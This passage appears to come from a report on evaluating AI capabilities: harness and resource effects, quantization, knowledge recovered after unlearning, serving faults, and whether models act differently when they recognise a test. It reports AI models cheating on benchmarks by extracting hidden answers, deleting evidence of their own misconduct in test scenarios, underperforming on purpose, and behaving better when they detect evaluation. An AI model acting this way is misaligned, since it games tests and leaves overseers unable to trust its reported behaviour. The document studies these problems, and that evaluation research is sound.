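A model's performance depends partly on the conditions it runs under, so an auditor can't predict it from the model's internals alone, even after reading them correctly. For instance, adding four worked examples to the prompt raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on logic questions from 50% to 82% without changing its weights. Changes to the software, memory, computing budget or numerical precision can matter just as much.

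### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. A player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with human players, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that the model solved 60% of the games. In September 2026, the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in another, the Provider Adapter.

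The harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one request to the next. In the Standard harness, the model keeps any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and summarises the conversation when it gets long, which OpenAI calls compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
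| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. The published score of 62.7% used the maximum setting, and the published score of 99.9% used the high setting. When both runs use the maximum setting, the Provider Adapter adds 35.9 points.

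The table also shows that the benefit of more reasoning effort depends on the harness. Raising effort from low to maximum adds 45 points in the Standard harness but less than 1 in the Provider Adapter. An evaluator who tested only one harness would misjudge how much extra effort helps in the other.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the official harness lowered the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used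 a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra found an even larger gain from the same two changes. OpenAI doesn't report a separate score for each change.

The Standard harness compares models from different companies when all have the same minimal interface and must decide for themselves what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter measures what Astra can do with the memory features its developer built, which is closer to what someone using OpenAI's products gets. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires success under only some conditions, so the 99.9% score is better evidence of what Astra can do. An evaluator with only the Standard score would have badly underestimated Astra.

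Comparing scores from different harnesses and effort settings can be misleading. Many people compared the 99.9% in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still much higher than 7.8%, but about 37 of the 92 points in the popular comparison come from changing the harness and the effort setting.

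Tools also change what a model can do. In a third harness, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote maze solvers, planners and programs to track each game's state. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the people it tested had no code interpreter. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, similarly reports some coding scores for a model and its agent software together, because the software affects the result.

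### Time, tokens and machines

An AI agent's score on programming tasks depends partly on the computer it works on. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) compared runs of the same Claude model with the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal. Only the available memory and processing power varied. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no cap on resources than with the recommended limits strictly enforced.

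The score increased for two reasons. At the strictest setting, the system shut down any task that exceeded its limit even briefly, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Tripling the limits cut those errors to 2.1% but didn't significantly raise the score, because the agent would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Above three times the limits, the score rose by almost 4 percentage points while errors fell by only 1.6 percentage points, because the extra memory let the agent use approaches that had been impossible before.

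In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of standard software. Under a tight memory limit, the machine runs out of memory before they start writing the solution, while models that write the mathematics from scratch succeed. A generous limit would remove that difference, so the memory limit can determine which of two models looks better.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences below 3 points on such tests unless the set-ups match. It has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, perhaps because heavy traffic slows the model's responses, but it hasn't measured this formally.

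Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted Anthropic's method for setting resource limits and now allows 8 hours for every task, which frontier models rarely reach. The remaining errors come largely from refusals and from models exceeding their output token limit. Claude Sonnet 5 was especially prone to exceeding this limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens across the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and a setting that raises its output limit was off, so its score partly reflects that configuration. The benchmark's maintainers now require new runs after any change to the tasks, tools or resources, but only require regrading old runs after a change to the grading.

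### When a model cheats

The rule for scoring a test can affect the result more than the machine that runs it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026), which tests what AI agents can do, tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

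| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same runs of the same model. METR doesn't consider any of them robust.

According to Harding and Sharadin, a model that exploits a bug isn't attempting the task, so the run is no evidence of whether it could do the task. That is a reason to exclude such runs, but excluding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. Counting cheating as failure gives a reasonable picture of how much legitimate work a user would get with those prompts, though the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting it as success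 mixes ability at the tasks with skill at exploiting the test.

The choice also affects how the model compares with others. Under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR concluded, partly from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that the model's software skills were not far beyond the state of the art.

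A harness can make cheating harder. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, reran SWE-bench Multilingual with the projects' later history hidden and most network access blocked, so that agents couldn't look up the published fixes. Scores on the standard and stricter harnesses differed by less than 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6 but by 9.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting. So the same harness can inflate one model's score far more than another's. Cursor publishes a rival benchmark, so independent confirmation would help.

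### Lower numerical precision

Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantization replaces it with a shorter one, which saves memory and makes the model cheaper to run. In its simplest form, the software rounds each weight w in a block to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), with Δ = (largest absolute weight in the block)/2^(N−1),

where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. A weight of 30 becomes 25 at 4 bits and 29.7 at 8.

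Quantization often reduces performance only slightly on short questions. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested five models on four benchmarks and found a drop of at most 3.1 points. An evaluator who ran only these benchmarks would miss much larger losses on other tasks.

Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five models on finding facts in long texts, reasoning about novels and writing long answers. On average, 8-bit versions lost less than 1 point, while three 4-bit methods lost 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points. Losses varied widely between models. With the worst of the 4-bit methods, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on finding facts in texts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens in various languages. Qwen 2.5 72B, a model of similar size, gained 0.6 points with the same method on the same test.

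The losses generally grew with the length of the text, which Mekala and colleagues suggest may be due to accumulating rounding errors in how the model tracks word positions. They were also larger in languages other than English. Quantization can also change how often a model answers. When asked to write biographies, Llama 3.1 70B gave no checkable claims in 29% of cases at full precision and in 52% with the worst 4-bit method. These replies count as errors, so the lower factuality score is partly due to the model declining to answer more often.

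Quantizing a reasoning model, which stores its numbers in fewer bits, can make it less accurate and lengthen the working it writes before answering. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, reduced a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 3 bits. Its accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its average working grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. With a different 3-bit method, its accuracy was 71.6%, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine the loss. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family lost only 4.0% on average across five benchmarks with the first method.

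In 139 of the small model's 265 failures, the right answer appeared in the working, but the model didn't give it as the final answer. If the model had stopped at the right answer each time, it would have scored 74.8%. This estimate is generous, because long working can pass through several candidate answers, but it is still well below 85.6%. Quantization therefore seems to have damaged the model's ability to find answers as well as its ability to settle on them.

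Lotfi and colleagues found that rounding changed the model's predictions most where the model was already uncertain. At those points, the quantized model was more likely to write words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which start new lines of reasoning. Lowering the scores of 50 such words cut these failures by up to 58% without further training. An evaluator who saw only the 47.0% might conclude that the model had lost an ability, even though a change to the sampling software could partly restore it.

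The performance of other reasoning models also depends on their settings. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) recommends 8-bit versions, and 4-bit versions that round only the weights, because they perform nearly as well as the originals. It found larger losses on harder tasks and in models trained by reinforcement learning. Letting quantized models reason for longer improved their results only up to a point, after which the results could get worse.

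### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Quantization can also restore knowledge that a developer has tried to remove. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget particular data, such as private records or copyrighted books. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that quantizing models after unlearning brought back much of the forgotten material. With unlearning methods that try to preserve the model's other knowledge, full-precision models retained an average of 21% of the material they were meant to forget, and the same models quantized to 4 bits retained 83%.

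In one test, a model received the beginning of a passage from the Harry Potter novels and was scored on how closely its continuation matched the book, with 100 as a perfect match.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Same model after one kind of unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | Not given | 13.6 |

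Quantizing the unlearned model to 4 bits makes it reproduce the novels almost as closely as the quantized original model does, although at full precision it looks as if it had never trained on them.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. Developers train very gently to avoid damaging the rest of the model, so most weights barely move. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 34 in the earlier example, where the step is 25. At 4 bits, both values round to 25 and the change disappears, but at 8 bits they round to 29.7 and 34.4, so the change survives. Some weights are close enough to a rounding boundary that even a small change moves them across it at 4 bits. If weights are spread evenly, a change of 4 does this about 16% of the time.

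Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) add another explanation in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They find that the forgetting holds only within a narrow range of weight values, so rounding errors can easily push the model outside it. The two explanations are compatible but suggest different tests. If the second is largely right, random noise of the same size as the rounding errors should also bring back the forgotten text.

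Wang and colleagues report a smaller recovery on news articles, from about 13% to 54% of the original model's memory. It is smaller partly because their percentages correspond to a comparison with the original at full precision, which scores 58.4 for reproducing the articles. The quantized original scores only 34.2, and measured against that score, the recovery would reach over 90%.

Some newer unlearning methods are much more robust to quantization. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) freeze the original weights, train small additional matrices, and merge these into the model. This allows bigger training steps, so more of the changes survive rounding. At 4 bits, the method kept the model's memory of the removed books near zero in some settings and improved performance on knowledge the model should keep by up to 7.93 points.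 Wang and colleagues' own method lowered one model's score for knowledge of the removed articles from 53.7 to 29.3 at 4 bits, but the model's score for knowledge it should have kept also fell, from 48.8 to 31.6.

These experiments mostly concern books and news, and there is less evidence about dangerous knowledge. *KUDA* (2026) tested its unlearning method on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge and found no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit quantization raised the score for knowledge of the removed material by 9.43 points on news articles and lowered it by 5.42 on books. Recovery therefore depends on the unlearning method and the data, and an evaluator can't predict it from a test at full precision. If a company tests an unlearned model at 16 bits and releases its weights, the evaluation doesn't cover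 the 4-bit copies that people with ordinary computers are likely to run.

### Faults in serving

The tested and deployed versions can also differ by accident. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults in Anthropic's systems that made Claude's answers worse for some users in August and early September 2025.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of requests, but a routine change to how Anthropic balanced traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. The second made improbable tokens likely, so Thai characters could appear in an English answer. The third was in the software that picks the next token. Anthropic had rewritten that software to fix an error caused by mixing two levels of numerical precision, and the rewrite exposed a deeper fault that sometimes discarded the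 most probable token. Whether this happened depended on apparently unrelated details, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Averaging may also have hidden it. Suppose misrouted requests succeed 20 percentage points less often than normal ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average success rate falls by 0.16 points, which is too little for an ordinary benchmark to detect. If 16% are misrouted, it still falls by only 3.2 points. But an affected user could have a much worse experience than the average suggests, because later requests in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server.

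Anthropic gives no benchmark scores for the faulty service, so the size of the performance loss is unknown. The faults also varied by supplier, with misrouting peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. Examining the weights could not have revealed these faults, because they were in the software and machines that ran the model.

### What a capability claim must specify

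Carro and colleagues ask evaluators to report the model version, settings, tools and budget. To make a usable capability claim, evaluators must also state the numerical precision, the rest of the harness, the safeguards and the required reliability. For example, an evaluator might report that version 2 of the model solves 90% of these tasks on the first attempt when it runs at 4 bits with a code interpreter, refusal safeguards on, and a budget of 8 hours and 2 million tokens per task.

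When safeguards cause a model to refuse a task, its benchmark score falls just as it would if the model lacked the skill. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to both the final model and a version it calls "railfree", apparently one without the usual safeguards, so readers need to know which version a score describes.

A capability claim should also specify a success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours fails half the time on tasks of that length, which is too unreliable for an unattended system that has to succeed 99% of the time.

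To support a claim that a model can't do something, an evaluator has to test the model with the strongest harness and largest budget a likely user could have, and test the quantized versions people will run. Changes in precision affect a model's activations as well as its answers, so the evaluator should also recheck any probe on the version in use before relying on the probe's cut-off.

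## Whether models behave differently when they recognise a test

If a model recognises a test and behaves better as a result, its score may not reflect how it behaves for its users. Researchers call recognising a test "evaluation awareness". It is harder to correct for than memory limits or rounding errors, because an evaluator can copy a deployed system's memory and precision but can't easily make a test look like real use.

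Running more tests of the same kind doesn't correct for a model's ability to recognise them. Suppose a model would destroy evidence in 5% of real situations that gave it a motive, never does so when it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of tests. Its measured rate would be 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%, and running ten times as many tests would only make that estimate more precise. In the formula that weights P(B | c) by how common each context is, most test contexts would be recognisable as tests, which lowers P(B | c), while deployment contexts would not be.

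Evaluators already face this problem. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime because the model often said they were tests. The blogger Willison quotes this explanation from the model's system card, Anthropic's report on its testing and risks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator of another frontier model declined to give any verdict on its alignment for the same reason.

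### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

A model's activations may differ between tests and ordinary use. The model may write that it seems to be in a test, and it may behave differently as a result. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues for treating these separately.

Developers mostly measure test recognition by having another model search a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests. Such remarks can become rarer even as recognition becomes more common. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the share of interactions in which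 the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Asking afterwards may also inflate the measured rate, because the question itself can suggest to the model that it was being tested.

Effects on behaviour are harder to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models on harmful requests with different framings. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If the models were behaving well only because they recognised a test, telling them that the situation was real should have increased compliance. Perhaps any sentence that stresses the stakes makes these models more cautious.

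### What probes find

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) published the first detailed probing study, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They asked Llama 3.3 70B questions such as whether it was aware of being evaluated, and gave it two copies of each question, one followed by "yes" and the other by "no". To get a direction, they averaged the difference between the model's activations at the two answers. They then scored 400 new prompts, half typical of tests and half typical of ordinary use, by how far the activations lay along that direction.

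This probe reached an AUROC of 0.816. A random direction at the same layer reached 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. The 0.816 is somewhat inflated, because Nguyen and colleagues chose among 80 layers using the same 400 prompts. But the gap between the probe and these baselines is large, so the activations do contain something that separates the two groups.

The probe classified 100% of the insider-trading prompts and 94% of the sandbagging prompts from existing deception tests as tests. In some of these sets, it also tended to rate conversations in which the assistant acted deceptively as more test-like than honest ones. The probe may therefore respond partly to deception, or to how contrived a deceptive script sounds.

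Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that the signal grows with model size according to a power law, and suggested using the trend to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. Their measure of the signal was

distance from chance = |AUROC − 0.5|,

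at whichever layer made it largest. An AUROC of 0.2 therefore counts the same as 0.8. That is reasonable for asking whether information is present, but a probe that ranks tests the wrong way round isn't detecting what its makers intended.

The evidence for a power law is thin. The paper names only ten models in the four families it analyses, and three of those families have just one or two sizes. It leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, on the grounds that they may have seen benchmark questions in training. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) checked whether Qwen models could complete these particular questions from memory and whether the questions were unusually predictable to them, and found no sign of either. Its results for six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of Gemma 2 were as follows.

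| Model | Probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 50.7% |

As model size increases, the signal rises and falls in Qwen and declines steadily in Gemma 2. Chaudhary and colleagues used Gemma 3, so their Gemma results don't directly contradict these. The right-hand column shows how often each model correctly classified a prompt as a test or ordinary use, with 50% as chance. The two Qwen models with the highest probe scores did slightly worse than chance.

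In the two largest Qwen models, the signal peaked only 2% to 3% of the way through the network. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly and make it available earlier. A simpler explanation, that the probe is picking up vocabulary, seems at least as likely, because an activation that early in the network mostly reflects the word at its position.

Nayan and colleagues probed 35 models and got their highest AUROC, 0.86, from Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest. Manek's highest, 0.873, also came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Across Nayan and colleagues' models, the strength of the probe signal had almost no correlation with how well a model could classify transcripts as tests when asked (rank correlation −0.11). Training models to follow instructions raised their AUROC on this classification task by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in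 parameters raised it by only about 0.07.

Heidari and colleagues compared probe scores with mentions of tests in the answers of six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In each model, a probe at the best layer separated honesty-test prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of test awareness. The correlation between a prompt's probe score and how clearly the model's answer mentioned a test never exceeded 0.19.

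The probe's correlation of 0.188 in Qwen3-32B is not as weak as it looks. About 95% of the model's answers got the same score of zero, so even a probe that ranked every answer mentioning a test above all the others would reach only about 0.39. A more serious problem is that random directions reached 0.134 in Qwen3-32B and did better than the probe in four of the six models.

### Tests, or text that looks like a test

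Test questions often come with lettered options and a fixed layout, while users write however they like. A probe trained to separate the two might detect the layout. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by having another model rewrite users' requests as benchmark questions. She also used the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning test as test material that didn't look like a benchmark. Devbunova trained one probe on ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary requests, matched for length, and another on all four groups.

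| Prompts | Classified as tests by the standard probe | Classified as tests by the probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from the dialogue test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe detected almost nothing but format. Rewriting the requests in formal academic prose, without the benchmark layout, barely changed its output, so it was not responding to general style.

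The second probe classified none of 920 prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks as tests. It should have recognised them if it had learned the real distinction between testing and use, as Devbunova concludes it did. It may only have learned to recognise the four sources of its training examples, which also supplied the examples used to evaluate it. The opening line of an everyday dialogue also gives a model little reason to suspect a test.

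Nayan and colleagues asked 32 models to classify Devbunova's prompts. The best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508, about chance, because it called nearly everything in benchmark format a test. In another experiment, rewording questions lowered the same model's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, while a probe trained on the original wording still reached at least 0.98. The probe therefore didn't depend on exact wording, but it may have relied on topic, because rewording keeps the topic and tests tend to cover different topics from real requests.

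### A model that marks the tests it recognises

To check whether a probe detects recognition, researchers need to know which prompts the model recognised as tests. They can't determine this from a prompt's source or the model's remarks, so Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism that reveals it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the section sign, §, to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it not to discuss tests or the sign in its reasoning.

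When told in its prompt that it belonged to this family, the model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, but to only 5.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It also added the sign to 14.8% of its answers to real users. Also telling the model that this was an evaluation raised the rate on HarmBench to 94.3%. The sign depends on what the model has been told about evaluation, but without being told, the model adds it mostly in response to exam-style questions.

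Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They used linear probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes more likely later. They built all of these on the original model, so none could learn what the sign meant. Across four sets of prompts, the best version of each method had a median AUROC of 0.661 for probes, 0.632 for oracles and 0.717 for the lens. These figures overstate the methods' performance because they come from the best of many readings.

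One probe reached 0.931 on a set of reasoning problems, but every prompt in the set began with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The same probe scored 0.477 on real users' prompts.

These failures don't prove the tools would fail on an ordinary model. The extra training may have changed how the model organism represents tests, and the sign may track exam-style questions more closely than it tracks any belief about testing. But an evaluator can't take a low probe reading as evidence that a model didn't recognise a test.

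### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

An evaluator can instead try to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested and watch what it does. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the best-known attempt. Its main test had 100 scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence of its own misconduct before a compliance scan. Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in over 80% of the scenarios and misbehaved in none.

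The researchers subtracted vectors from the model's activations while it answered. Some were sparse autoencoder features, including one for "fake or suspicious content", which had become more active on such scenarios during training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that a feature for "rationalism and AI safety" had also grown stronger. Other vectors came from pairs of descriptions. In one pair, the first described the assistant as being tested in a simulated conversation, and the second described it only as talking with a user. Subtracting the resulting vector pushes the model towards the second description.

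| Test | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misbehaves, unsteered | Misbehaves, awareness suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities for wrongdoing (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

The often-quoted rise in misbehaviour from 0% to 8% is the largest effect of any vector, on the test where suppression mattered most. Most vectors raised the rate to between 1% and 5% or had no effect on it, although all of them made the model mention tests less often. With awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved less than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.

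Suppression had a stronger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. Before suppression, that version mentioned tests less often, and suppressing some vectors made it misbehave more than Sonnet 4 did. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness probably accounts for part of the improvement during training, and that the model also improved in other ways. The difference between versions supports this, though it could also mean that later training made awareness harder to suppress.

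In longer conversations, where another model played the user and tried to provoke bad behaviour, suppressing some vectors again increased it. The model went along with harmful instructions more often but didn't start pursuing harmful aims of its own. Anthropic points out that recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles, so the effect doesn't require a scheming model.

### Damage and side effects

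Steering could cause misbehaviour for reasons unrelated to whether the model recognises a test. Strong enough steering can impair a model's reasoning, and a model that no longer thinks about consequences might delete a file because the scenario makes that the obvious next step. In one of Anthropic's examples, the steered model did its routine tasks and then deleted the incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have damaged the model's reasoning.

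Pushing the model along ten random sparse autoencoder features, at the same strength as the awareness features, produced no misbehaviour in the 100 scenarios. This control is the main evidence that a push of that size is not enough on its own to cause misbehaviour. Anthropic also excluded garbled answers.

This control covers only some of the vectors. Anthropic gave the sparse autoencoder features a standard length, but the vectors from paired descriptions varied in length, so a random feature of standard length isn't a matched comparison for them. The researchers also tuned the strength by hand to get the largest effects they could without obvious damage.

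Random features also can't rule out side effects on other concepts. A vector meant to represent testing might overlap with one for caution or refusal, whereas a random feature probably wouldn't. Anthropic considers this unlikely because its descriptions don't mention good or bad behaviour. But *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reviews evidence that steering even a seemingly harmless concept, such as self-awareness, can change both how often a model complies with unsafe requests and how often it refuses safe ones. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) traces part of this to interference with refusal. Removing the vectors' overlap with refusal didn't fully restore the models' safety.

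Nguyen and colleagues came across a clear case of the problem. They told Llama 3.3 70B to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%, and then steered it to try to undo this. They measured

recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%).

Steering with the awareness probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a statement about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. Steering with the best sparse autoencoder feature recovered 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons, included as an unrelated control, recovered 21.8%. The 25% is therefore weak evidence that awareness caused the underperformance.

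The direction of the effect can also differ between models. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B at three layers and found that it complied with fewer harmful requests when pushed towards "deployment" and more when pushed towards "evaluation". The change was 7.5 percentage points, and random vectors had no such effect. Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern. So either recognising a test makes some models less careful, or at least one of the vectors affects something besides recognition.

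Stricter controls are possible. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines comparison vectors built the same way as the real one but with randomised signs. For an awareness vector, researchers could choose at random which description in each pair counts as the test. They could also apply an awareness vector to a model known to behave the same in tests and in use. If the model then misbehaved more, the steering would have to be the cause.

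Some evidence from Sonnet 4.5 doesn't depend on steering. Anthropic sampled 1,000 answers from the earlier version and looked only at those that didn't mention a test. The activity of the awareness features predicted which of these answers were misaligned slightly better than chance. This suggests that the features matter in the unmodified model, but they explain little of the variation in misalignment.

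### Steering a model whose response to tests is known

In Donnelly and colleagues' model organism, successful suppression should make the section sign disappear, whereas nobody knows what it should look like in a released model. The team steered the organism with the difference between average activations on prompts that describe an evaluation and on prompts that describe deployment, and compared this with adding a sentence to the prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers with the sign.

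| Prompts | Unsteered | Steered towards deployment | Told that it is deployed | Told that it isn't an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7 | 90.6 | 98.3 | 0.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9 | 79.1 | 97.9 | 0.5 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2 | 37.9 | 61.0 | 0.9 |
| HarmBench | 5.0 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Real users' prompts | 14.8 | 0.9 | 7.6 | 0.2 |

Steering nearly eliminated the sign of test recognition where it was already rare, but left it in most answers to the questions that the model most reliably recognised as tests. If steering barely changes a model's behaviour, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model behaves the same in tests and in use, because the steering may not have removed the recognition. Sonnet 4.5's rate on financial crimes stayed at 0% under steering, which could mean that the model behaves well or that the steering vectors didn't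 work on those scenarios.

A single sentence denying that the model was being evaluated worked much better. Telling the model instead that it was deployed changed little on the exam questions, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated. The denial worked because the model organism treated it as true. A model that had learned not to rely on such statements might treat the denial as a further sign of a test.

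The vector that steered best was also one of the poor detectors, with a median AUROC of 0.485 for predicting the sign. Luikham found the same split between steering and detection for lies.

### From steered tests to real use

The 8% for Sonnet 4.5 isn't an estimate of how often the model misbehaves for its users, because few of them put a model in charge of a company's files just before a compliance scan. Even if 8% were the right rate for those 100 scenarios, it would mean only 0.8 cases per million conversations if 1 conversation in 100,000 resembled them.

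The rate measured under steering may not be right for the scenarios either. It would be too low if steering only partly suppressed the model's recognition of the test, and too high if steering damaged the model or weakened its tendency to refuse. The steered model is also in an artificial state, because it reads a contrived scenario while steering pushes its activations away from those that such scenarios normally produce. A convincing version of the same scenario might produce quite different activations.

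A steered result is more useful for deciding how far to trust an unsteered one. Given these experiments, 0 out of 100 is not strong evidence that Sonnet 4.5 would behave well in a situation it took to be real. The comparison with Sonnet 4 is somewhat reassuring, but it compares a steered model with an unsteered one, and Sonnet 4 may also have recognised some of the tests.

Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour much. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models and that its activations largely distinguish evaluations from real use. Anthropic also reports that this has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

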